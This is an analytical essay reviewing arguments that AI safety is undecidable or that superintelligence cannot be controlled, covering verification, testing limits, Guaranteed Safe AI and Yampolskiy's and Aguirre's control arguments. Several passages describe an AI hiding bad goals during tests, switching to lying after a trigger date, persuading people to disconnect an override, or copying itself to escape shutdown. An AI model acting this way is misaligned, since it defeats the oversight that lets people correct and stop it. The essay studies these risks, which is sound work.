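Checking could also take far too long. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs to try. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows 2^800 inputs, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

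A language model always finishes computing its next word, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may never stop. The judge function has only approved single outputs, which doesn't show that a long sequence of them is safe. Melo and colleagues note that some recent reasoning models make this worse, because their developers deliberately make the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop.

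Guaranteeing that a program halts also does less to make safety decidable than the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, harms someone if T has finished by then, and otherwise stops. This program halts on every input. But it is harmless for every n if and only if T never halts, so no algorithm can tell, for every T, whether the program is safe. Forced halting makes safety decidable only if the inputs are also limited. Melo and colleagues' worked example meets this condition by fixing the input's length, but their more general statements omit it.

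They also suggest giving the AI a reason to stop. In their formula, the AI's utility U depends on its reward R for reaching a state s, minus a cost C that keeps growing with the running time t:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Eventually the penalty exceeds any possible reward, so the AI should prefer to finish. They compare this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water because he doesn't know how to end the spell. The method only works if the AI really has this utility function, and MIRI considers getting a chosen goal into a system the most basic problem. A counter that cuts off the computation is more reliable because it works whatever the AI's goals are, provided the AI can't tamper with it. Neither method undoes what the AI has already done, which might include starting another program that has no counter.

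### The fifth Busy Beaver number

The Busy Beaver problem is undecidable, but people can solve some cases of it. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a very simple machine can run before it stops. The machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It has n states, each with one rule for what to do on reading a 0 and another for a 1. Many of these machines run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s and eventually stops.

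No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would let us solve the halting problem for these machines. We could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it was still running after that, it would never halt. The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem in 2016 to show how difficult containment would be in practice. They reported that the five-state case was still open. The record holder was a machine found in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. The 2021 version kept the same text. One expert, Allen Brady, had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that the record was the true value.

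An online collaboration called bbchallenge has since proved it, and announced the proof on July 2, 2024, in *We have proved "BB(5) = 47,176,870"*. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works. After removing duplicates and irrelevant variations, the collaborators had 181,385,789 machines left to settle. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which could handle some large family of machines. A decider is a sound verifier that returns "halts", "doesn't halt" or, when it can't tell, "unknown". The deciders settled all but 13 machines, and people proved one by one that each of those runs forever.

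One of the 13 machines runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would need over 10^26 years to get that far. This machine shows that people can sometimes prove what a program will do even when no computer could follow it step by step, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues claim that deciding whether a program will do harm requires simulating it.

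The project also shows how a weak checker can supervise something much stronger. A contributor known only as mxdys finished the proof in the spring of 2024 using Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Blanchard and colleagues say that readers who trust Coq only have to read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions, so they don't have to trust mxdys or understand the whole proof.

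This success gives only limited reason for optimism about AI. A five-state machine starts with an empty tape and never interacts with people, and "halts" has an exact definition, unlike "harms humans". Even six-state machines seem to be too hard. About 1,200 of them remained unsolved when Blanchard and colleagues wrote, and they predict, partly as a joke about Brady, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

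One of the difficult six-state machines is called Antihydra. It amounts to starting with the number 8 and applying a simple rule over and over:

- if x is even, replace it with 3x/2
- if x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra stops if the sequence ever has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance of this at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody knows how to prove that it won't happen. So people can have very strong evidence about a program without a guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can be badly wrong if the probabilistic model is wrong, and anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has the same problem.

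A program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. It matters more whether somebody designed the program to be easy to check. A program with a million lines that each print "hello" is very easy to check, while Antihydra fits on one line and nobody has yet proved whether it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse than a busy beaver because it would have far more states. They may be right, but the number of states is weak evidence for that.

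### Truths that a verifier can't prove

There is another reason we may be unable to prove whether a machine halts. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute, including the statement that the system is consistent. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine will run forever, but ZF alone is not enough to prove that it will.

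Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some AIs will be safe even though the verifier's formal system can't prove it. This is true, and the 748-state machine gives an example. If someone adds a harmful last step to it, a verifier that relies on ZF can never certify the machine as safe, even if it is. But this is another strange program that nobody needs, and the theorem doesn't show that useful AIs would be like it.

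Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also start from Gödel and Turing and argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. But a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still be predictable in the one that matters. I can't tell which move Stockfish will choose, for example, but I know it will be legal.

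### Finite machines and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Unlike Turing's machines, which have an endless tape, real computers have a fixed amount of memory and so a limited number of possible states. Left to itself, a real computer must eventually stop or repeat itself, so in principle someone could check everything it might do. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single finite system, although the search could take impossibly long. But he thinks finite memory doesn't avoid undecidability in general, because of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

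A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a family tree. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. His proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. A complete record of a machine's run can be written as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each square of the tape. A logical statement can describe a grid in which the first row is the starting position, each later row follows from the one before, and the machine has stopped in some row. A finite grid can fit this description only if the machine halts. The opposite statement, that a structure does not fit the description, is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine runs forever.

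Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. He says an AI needs such a guarantee because it might modify itself into any configuration. But if its operators limit how much memory it can ever use, it has only finitely many possible configurations, and an exhaustive check is again possible in principle. The theorem applies only if memory has no upper limit.

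He presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, but it doesn't address most of what they propose. Their main proposal is to build systems from proven parts, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out. They don't rely on the finiteness of real computers, because they realise that checking a computer exhaustively would take a much larger one.

### Can safety survive self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem is about an AI that rewrites itself. Let Φ be the modification procedure, so that Φ(x) is the program that results from modifying program x. He asks which programs keep the same safety status after one modification:

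PRESERVE = {x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe}

He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether it belongs to this set. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, since keeping the same safety status when modified is a property that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem considers one modification procedure at a time, so it doesn't exactly cover arbitrary modifications. It covers arbitrary starting programs, while developers would start from one they had chosen. It also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply if engineers design a procedure that never does this.

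Two other assumptions are odd. The first is that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe, although most people would call it harmless. This is easy to repair, since the proof only needs Φ to preserve the status of some programs and not others. The second, more restrictive assumption is that the effect of Φ depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. A real self-modifying system edits its code, and might treat two programs differently even though they behave identically.

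The theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. In a toy counterexample, a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 13, and each modification adds 1 to every answer. A program that always answers 12 is safe now and unsafe after one modification, so this procedure meets the theorem's conditions. But a program that starts by always answering 14 will answer 15 after one modification, then 16, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and anyone can see that it will never answer 13.

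He also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor that can fully check a general AI must be a general AI itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and the chain never ends. But his proof assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can break its safety. A supervisor could instead be a small, fixed program that only checks proofs, as Coq checked mxdys's proof. The AI would have to do the hard work of finding the proof.

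This suggests letting the AI modify itself only if it supplies a proof that the new version is safe and the checker accepts the proof. Software engineers call the general idea proof-carrying code. If the first version is safe, the definition of safety is right, and the AI can't bypass or alter the checker, then every later version will be safe too. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply once people restrict the permitted modifications, which would remove some of the AI's capacity for self-improvement.

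The system would have to give up any improvement that was safe but couldn't be proved safe, or whose proof was too long to find. It would also have to wait for the checker's result before each change, and it would have trouble replacing the checker. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the checker couldn't fully verify a successor that used the same logic. The system's designers would probably have to leave the checker alone or replace it themselves.

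Learning would probably be the largest loss. Developers improve today's AI mainly by training it on more data, which changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody knows how to prove that the result is safe in any broad sense. Under this rule, an AI couldn't improve itself that way until somebody found out how to prove it.

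## Limits on testing, verifying and filtering learned systems

Real computers have limited memory, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore applies Rice's theorem only to idealised models. For deployed language models, the obstacle is how long the checking would take.

### Why checking every case takes so long

An input of L bits can take 2^L values, so each extra bit doubles the number of cases to test. A computer can try all the values of a thirty-bit input, about a billion, but not every possible input as long as an ordinary sentence.

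Complexity theorists study which problems have a shortcut that avoids trying every input. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with quickly checkable evidence. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, because a correctly filled grid proves that it does. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer comes with such evidence. "Is this system safe on every input?" is usually in coNP, because one harmful input proves that it isn't, but a "yes" answer may have no comparably short proof.

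An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A coNP-complete problem is one of the hardest problems in coNP. No known method solves every case of such problems in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. In the same paper, they introduced a program called Reluplex and used it to check prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 units. So people can solve the cases they care about even when a problem is hard in general, at least when those cases are small. Today's language models are vastly larger than the networks Reluplex checked.

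### Does it help to tolerate a small error?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, uses this kind of hardness to argue against trying to align highly capable AI at all. Yao gives five reasons: safe systems are too rare to find; safety is too hard to check, which is the best proved of the five; safety requires disaster data that nobody can collect; a safe system must follow more rules than a network can store; and training makes systems less safe as it makes them more capable.

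That proof starts with a logical formula containing m true-or-false variables. The formula is a tautology if it is true whatever values the variables take. "A or not A" is a tautology, but "A or B" is not, because it is false when both are false. The next step is to build a system that reads in values for the variables, behaves safely if they make the formula true, and behaves unsafely if they make it false. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast method for checking the safety of any such system would therefore also be a fast method for recognising tautologies, which is a coNP-complete problem.

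This is valid, but it concerns perfect safety, which engineers rarely demand. It would matter a great deal if, as Yao claims, the barrier remains when people tolerate a small error rate, and a standard of one failure in a billion falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

The proof covers only tolerances below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of bits in the input. Any such tolerance requires perfection, because even one unsafe input would exceed it. With 3 bits, for example, there are 8 possible inputs, so a single unsafe one means an error rate of 12.5%, which is above a tolerance of 10%.

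With 29 bits there are about 537 million inputs. A tolerance of one in a billion still allows no unsafe inputs, so the proof applies, but a computer could try every input. At 30 bits there are more than a billion inputs, so the tolerance allows one unsafe input and the proof no longer applies. The proof therefore never covers the case Yao needs, a large system held to a standard of one in a billion.

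Someone could repair the proof by starting with a system that already fails on exactly as many inputs as the tolerance allows, and asking whether it fails on one more. This question is as hard as recognising tautologies. But engineers don't need to distinguish a system just above the tolerance from one just below it. If they can leave a margin, they can test at random, and about 3 billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. This only works if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Nobody can guarantee that for a system that people will attack, or that can create new situations itself, and this seems a more serious problem than coNP-completeness.

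Yao also offers a general theorem that, under certain conditions, extends impossibility results about perfect safety to every positive error tolerance. The proof wrongly assumes that every system meeting a loose standard also meets a stricter one. Perfectly safe systems could be extremely rare even if systems with an error rate below 1% were fairly common.

Yao's own simulation illustrates this. Of 50,000 very simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had an error rate below 1%, whereas the theorem would make that share zero.

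Even if safe systems really are rare, that wouldn't show that they are hard to build. A system that reads 4 bits has 16 possible inputs, and there are 65,536 ways to answer each of them 0 or 1. If only one of those ways is safe, someone choosing at random will almost certainly miss it. But designers don't choose at random, and Yao's example of the safe one is a system that always outputs 0, which is about the easiest system to build.

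### What tests from the outside can't certify

Agarwal argues that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and fast, but not all three. The argument rests partly on how hard it is to check neural networks and partly on what anyone can learn from a finite number of tests.

Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above some threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if it answers "yes" to at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical answers from both. If the tester must never pass a misaligned system, they have to reject both, including the aligned one.

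A test at 0.05 would have told them apart. To get a general result, Agarwal lets the boundary between aligned and misaligned fall wherever the tester has left the widest gap. After n tests, this leaves a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide in which the tester wrongly rejects aligned systems. Real testers would usually have some idea where the boundary was, but would also face far more complicated systems with far more gaps.

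A bigger limitation is that the tester in this proof sees only the system's answers. Anyone who can read the program can look up θ. Agarwal's introduction mentions a sorting algorithm, which people trust because they can prove that it sorts every list correctly. The proof works from the code, so nobody has to test the infinitely many possible lists. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same assumption as Agarwal when he argues that a verifier restricted enough to always finish will miss any behaviour outside the window it inspects, which is true of a verifier that only watches behaviour.

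Agarwal also ran an experiment that shows how much reading the network can help. The network had 32 hidden units and was supposed to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. Interval bound propagation takes a range of inputs and works through the network layer by layer to calculate a range that must contain the output. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square without testing the infinitely many points in each box one at a time. For boxes covering 64% or more, the method was inconclusive.

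Agarwal treats this failure as confirmation of the theorem about finite tests, but there are more ordinary explanations. Interval methods don't account for how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, they give a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, although it is always 0. Dividing the square into smaller boxes would reduce this error but require more calculation. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so part of the square may really have been unsafe.

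Nobody can yet read a large language model in this way and find out whether it is aligned. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, says that current approaches have hardly any theoretical guarantees, except in particular settings with strong assumptions. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing models' behavior from the outside, and Agarwal's warning applies to those tests. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but Agarwal points out that this figure came from an internal set of tests and does not bound the model's behavior outside those tests.

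Test results can also go out of date. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, notes that further training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can remove a model's safeguards. A model that passed every test may therefore fail them after an update.

Developers could instead filter a model's inputs without changing the model itself. But Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues proved, in a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone. However, the proof doesn't cover every model, and operators can also limit the damage a model could do if a harmful request got through.

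### Two rules that fit the same evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks looking inside a model wouldn't solve the problem either. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), he compares two rules an AI might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie for its own ends. An AI following either rule would behave the same way in every test before that date. The date has passed without an AI taking over, but the second rule could use any later date, and there are infinitely many. Arvan concludes that people can't know whether an AI has learned a bad rule until it misbehaves.

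This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. A stone is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones people first dig up in 2031 will be blue. Everyone expects them to be green, although philosophers still disagree about what justifies that expectation.

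If this puzzle shows that we can't trust an AI, it seems to show that we can't trust anything. All the evidence about a bridge is consistent with its collapsing on a calm day in 2030. A medicine could become poisonous in the future, and a loyal friend could betray us for a large enough inheritance. We still trust bridges, medicines and friends, and we are often right to do so.

One reason is that having infinitely many alternatives doesn't make any of them likely. Suppose we give the honest rule a probability of 99%, the first dishonest one 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on, halving each time. There are infinitely many dishonest rules, but their probabilities add up to only 1%. Arvan is right that the evidence can't rule them all out, but to show that safety tests give at best an "illusion" of success, he also needs a reason to think that the dishonest rules are likely.

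One possible objection to comparing AI with bridges and medicines is that those don't act strategically. Writing in Scientific American, Arvan argues, as MIRI does, that an AI with bad goals would do best to hide them during tests. There is some evidence that awareness of tests affects models' behavior. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures later refused harmful prompts more often in safety tests.

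I think this reply is a good reason to trust tests of AI less than tests of bridges, but it is a different and weaker argument than Arvan's original. The puzzle about rules was supposed to apply to any AI, whereas the reply depends on whether AIs actually hide bad goals and how well people can catch them. Researchers can investigate both, and might learn to recognise deception inside a network or design tests that a model can't tell from ordinary use. Neither would produce certainty, but tests of bridges don't either.

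People are a harder comparison, because they do act strategically. Arvan accepts this, and thinks we can only make AI behave acceptably the way we make people behave, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. This might work for AIs about as capable as we are. But police only deter people they might catch, so the approach looks least reliable for a superintelligence.

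### Guaranteed Safe AI and provably safe systems

Melo and colleagues proposed instead to design systems that people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general way to do this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

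For example, suppose an AI operates the gates of a reservoir. In the world model, the water never rises by more than 2 cm in an hour and always falls when the gates are fully open. The specification is that the water must never go over the top of the dam. Engineers add a simple override that checks the level every hour and opens the gates fully for the next hour if the water is less than 2 cm from the top.

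The verifier now has two cases to check. If the water is at least 2 cm from the top, it can't go over within the hour. If it is closer, the override opens the gates and the level falls. So water that starts below the top will never go over it, whatever the AI does. As with Melo and colleagues' filter, the proof doesn't depend on how the AI works.

The guarantee holds only if its three parts are right and the equipment works. A storm might raise the water by 5 cm in an hour, which is impossible in the world model. A gate might jam, or the AI might persuade somebody to disconnect the override. The specification might also leave out a village downstream, in which case opening the gates could flood it even though every step of the proof is correct.

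The world model can be inexact as long as it includes the dangerous possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for uncertainty, so a guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm. But a reservoir is a fairly easy case. A general AI that talks to millions of people would need a world model that covered how they might react and a specification of what counts as harming them, and nobody has either.

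Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They point out that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically or physically impossible. They want powerful AIs to search for proofs of safety, which simple programs would then check, as in proof-carrying code. For learned systems, they suggest training a neural network, working out what algorithm it has learned, rewriting that algorithm as ordinary code, proving that the code is safe, and using it in place of the network. They also want hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof.

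Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee also depends on the specification, and on the hardware behaving as expected even under attack. It also assumes that what the network has learned can be converted into code simple enough to prove things about. This is plausible for a network that adds numbers, but much less so for one that writes essays, whose ability may consist of millions of small heuristics with no simple algorithm behind them. They call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. That goes too far unless "controllable" means "provably controllable", since a system might be under control without a proof.

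There has been some progress since. In 2024 Tegmark's research group reported a method that turns small networks trained on simple tasks into Python code, and it succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave Dalrymple a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop his approach. Agarwal says exact verification tools are already practical for moderate-sized parts of systems, such as embedded controllers. But nobody seems to have produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

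### Worst cases and systems built to be checked

The hardness results all concern worst cases, which may never come up. Yao gives the example of Quicksort, a popular sorting method that is slow on a few unlucky lists and fast on nearly all others. But Yao thinks advanced AI is different because a capable system with bad goals would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, which could turn every deployment into a worst case.

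This answer confuses two kinds of worst case. One is the worst input for a particular system. A clever adversary might find that input, so Yao is right that a guarantee should cover every input. The other is the system that is hardest to verify. The coNP-completeness proof is about this second kind, but engineers choose which system to build. The reservoir's override covers everything the AI might do with the gates, however clever or hostile the AI is, and its proof still takes only two cases.

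Yao's worry applies again if the AI can choose what the verifier checks. For example, an AI designing its own successor might produce a design in which a fault is very hard to find. But a sound verifier would reject any design it couldn't prove safe, so the AI would gain nothing by making the design confusing.

The worst-case results therefore rule out, on standard assumptions, a fast procedure that correctly judges every network it is given. They don't rule out a very capable system that comes with a proof of its own safety, and they don't establish how much capability designers would have to give up to build one. Yao's paper also allows for such a system, since its options include limiting what AI can do and building systems that are safe by construction.

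Requiring a safety proof could still make a system much less capable. The reservoir is easy to make safe partly because the AI controls only the gates. A company that wanted a superintelligence to cure diseases or run a business would have to give it many more ways to affect the world, and would need a world model and a specification that covered all of them. If that took decades longer than building a system without a proof, the company would be tempted to skip the proof.

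## The argument from the gap in intelligence and from endless exposure to risk

Engineers can make a system easier to verify by making it simpler, at some cost in capability. Yampolskiy's main argument is about something they couldn't change without giving up on superintelligence altogether, which is that it would be much smarter than they are. He makes the argument in pieces, across several papers. Put together, it runs:

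1. Nobody can explain all of a superintelligence's decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and understandable to people.
2. Nobody can precisely and consistently predict what it will do, even if they know its goals.
3. Nobody can verify with certainty that it is safe.
4. People control a system only if they can explain, predict and verify it.
5. Partial control is not enough, because one failure could mean extinction.
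6. So people can't control a superintelligence.

The first three premises are probably true as worded, but their standard for control is so strict that they are also true of many things people control well.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Yampolskiy wants explanations that are 100% accurate and that a person can completely understand. Nobody can give one for even a single move by the chess program Stockfish, which may examine millions of positions before choosing. A commentator can still say that the move wins a rook, which is usually all a player needs to know. The danger is that a simplified explanation might be false in the part that matters without anyone noticing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in *Keep the Future Human*, calls today's AI systems "largely unexplainable" because they consist mostly of inscrutable numbers. That is a serious problem with present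 methods, but it doesn't show that every possible AI would be as opaque.

Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction for the second premise in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

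At most, this proves that no unaided person can predict all of them. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen, without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. People can also predict with tools. Someone who is bad at chess can find out a chess program's next move by running an identical copy under the same conditions.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that the developers of Deep Blue, which played chess, and AlphaZero, which played Go, didn't know what move their programs would make each turn, but knew the programs would try to win. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though there is no shortcut for calculating their details. People who expect a superintelligence to escape human control also rely on some predictability. According to *The three main doctrines on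 the future of AI* (2025), they tend to think the details are impossible to predict, but still forecast that humanity won't survive.

Someone playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, which is reassuring only if the program is on their side. They can also unplug it, because the plug isn't part of the game and no chess move can protect it. A superintelligence acting in the real world might be able to prevent people from unplugging it. Whether they still could depends on its goals and what it can access, and neither follows from their inability to predict what it will do next.

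The third premise depends on the verification results, which allow people to certify particular systems designed to be checkable. Yampolskiy concedes this in theory, but he thinks that in practice the first AGI will probably come from people who aren't trying to build a checkable system. A big machine learning conference might have 10,000 attendees and its safety workshop about 100, so he gives safety-minded researchers about a 1% chance of building the first AGI. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers, the chance rises to only about 9%.

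Workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build AGI or how they'll build it. Even if the 91% figure were right, it would be a forecast of how researchers will behave, and they could behave differently. It supports the judgment that nobody will solve the problem in time, but the argument needs a premise about what is possible.

### How much control is enough?

The fourth premise is true only in a weak form. To control a system, people have to know something about how it will respond to them, but they don't have to know everything else. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a property called shutdown instructability, a version of the idea that an AI should follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They show that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. This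 holds even if nobody can predict the agent's other decisions.

Someone would still have to build a superintelligence with this property and check that the property was there. That might be extremely hard, since a system could follow shutdown orders in every test and ignore one later. But the task is narrower than understanding everything the system thinks.

Yampolskiy himself seems unsure about the fifth premise. He says there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is concerned. But he also describes a compromise in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and says the resulting system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". If a limited risk can be acceptable, partial control can be enough, at least for a system of limited capability.

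In his popular essay for Daily Philosophy, *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable", but the paper sets out to prove only that complete control is incompatible with safety.

### The order to disobey

That proof begins with a paradox about an AI that follows every order literally and is told to "Disobey!" To obey, it has to disobey, which violates the order, and refusing to obey violates the order too. Either way, Yampolskiy says, the AI is not under control. He compares this with Gödel's self-referential sentences and with the liar paradox, "This sentence is false."

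The paradox shows that nothing can obey every order that someone could put into words, but this is true regardless of intelligence. If someone added a text box to a tic-tac-toe program and typed "Disobey!" into it, the program couldn't obey either, though Yampolskiy considers tic-tac-toe programs fully controllable. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at a private hasn't lost control of the private, because he hasn't actually given an order.

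A designer could have the AI reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another one. If the AI then obeys an order to stop, its operator can still direct, correct and stop it. Yampolskiy also suggests the longer version "disobey my orders". If that refers only to later orders, it isn't a paradox, because the AI can do the opposite of whatever it is told next. An operator who wants it to stop can tell it to keep going.

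The rest of Yampolskiy's proof covers his three other types of control, ranging from a car that stops at the first safe place to one that drives to the gym without being asked. He argues that each type gives up some safety or some control, but his argument doesn't show how large the loss must be.

### Requisite variety

Other versions of the argument are meant to show that a less capable controller must fail. One version of Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent" what a lesser intelligence has designed. "Always" is too strong. A child can encrypt a message by adding a random number to each letter. If the list of numbers is as long as the message, stays secret and is never used again, no intelligence can work out the message from the encrypted text alone. A very clever spy might still get around the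 encryption by persuading the child to hand over the list.

The law of requisite variety, due to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, is more precise. It says that a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses for the range of disturbances it faces. In its simplest form:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a doctor sees patients with twelve different diseases and has three drugs, and patients with different diseases never end up in the same condition after taking the same drug. Each drug can then cure at most one disease, so the doctor can cure at most three, and the patients will end up in at least four different conditions.

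Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligence could do far more things than people have responses to. Yampolskiy also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He says people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't regulate it.

But Ashby's law depends on the assumption that different disturbances need different responses, and sometimes one response works for all of them. Cutting the power to a computer stops it whatever it was calculating, as long as it hasn't copied itself elsewhere. People can also reduce the variety they face. An AI that can only answer "yes" or "no" has two possible outputs, however intelligent it is. This restriction makes the AI less useful, and Yampolskiy argues that a general AI needs a nearly unlimited range of responses to cope with the real world. Verification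 involved the same trade-off between capability and safety, and Ashby's law doesn't determine how much capability must be given up for a given gain in safety.

Ashby also pointed out that a regulator that acts only on errors can never be perfect. A thermostat, for instance, turns on the heat only after the temperature has dropped. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would have no error to act on. Thermostats still keep houses comfortable, because a small error does little harm and leaves time to respond. A thermostat is a bad model for controlling a superintelligence, because the first large error might leave no chance to correct it.

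### Control Inversion

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues more broadly that meaningful human control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. He says such control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. As Jack Clark summarises it in *Import AI 435* (2025), Aguirre's warning is that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from people instead of granting it to them.

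Aguirre first argues that control is inherently adversarial, so people would be competing with something faster, more strategic and more capable. This is a good argument about an AI that wants to escape, but whether an AI competes with people depends on its goals. Yampolskiy quotes Everitt and Hutter, who agree that controlling a much smarter AI that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible, but point out that its designers choose its goals. MIRI would reply that nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into such a system. That reply is a strong objection to building one now, but it concerns the difficulty of alignment more than the gap in intelligence.

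Aguirre's second argument is that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, its differences from humans in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. An AI that works a thousand times faster than its overseer would do 8,000 hours of work, or about eleven months without a break, while the overseer slept for eight hours. The overseer couldn't review all of it and would probably have to rely on the AI's own summary.

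The overseer could instead make the AI wait for permission before it does anything important. However fast an AI running a dam thinks, the gates would stay shut until a person approved opening them. This gives people time to review a plan, but time alone doesn't make them able to understand it. If they approve every plan because they can't tell good ones from bad, their approval provides very little protection. They could still veto a plan, which is better than nothing, but they wouldn't know which ones to reject.

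Waiting is also a disadvantage when rivals don't wait. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a bodyguard, whom nobody wants to slow down while an enemy's AI attacks at full speed. The person who replied concedes that physical combat is one of the harder cases, and expects militaries to shift some decisions to automated systems, with bad consequences. A third argument in *Control Inversion* is about the social and technical setting in which companies develop AI, and pressure to delegate is an important part of it. People might keep the legal right to overrule an AI but stop exercising that right because every delay loses them money or makes them less safe. They could relieve the pressure by agreeing with their rivals to wait, though, so it doesn't make control impossible in principle.

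### Voters, shareholders and babies

Much of ordinary life depends on less capable parties controlling more capable ones. Voters know far less about monetary policy than central bankers do, yet through their governments they can limit a central bank's powers or replace its leaders. They can do this without following the bankers' reasoning, because they can see what has happened to prices and ask other economists.

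Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this kind of delegation works because the people who delegate can monitor the experts, judge their performance and take the power back. With a superintelligence the relationship might be reversed, since the AI would understand the public far better than the public understood it. Rost also argues that we should expect courts, elections and audits to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to tell what the institution is doing. If a superintelligence could mislead people about that, adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't help much.

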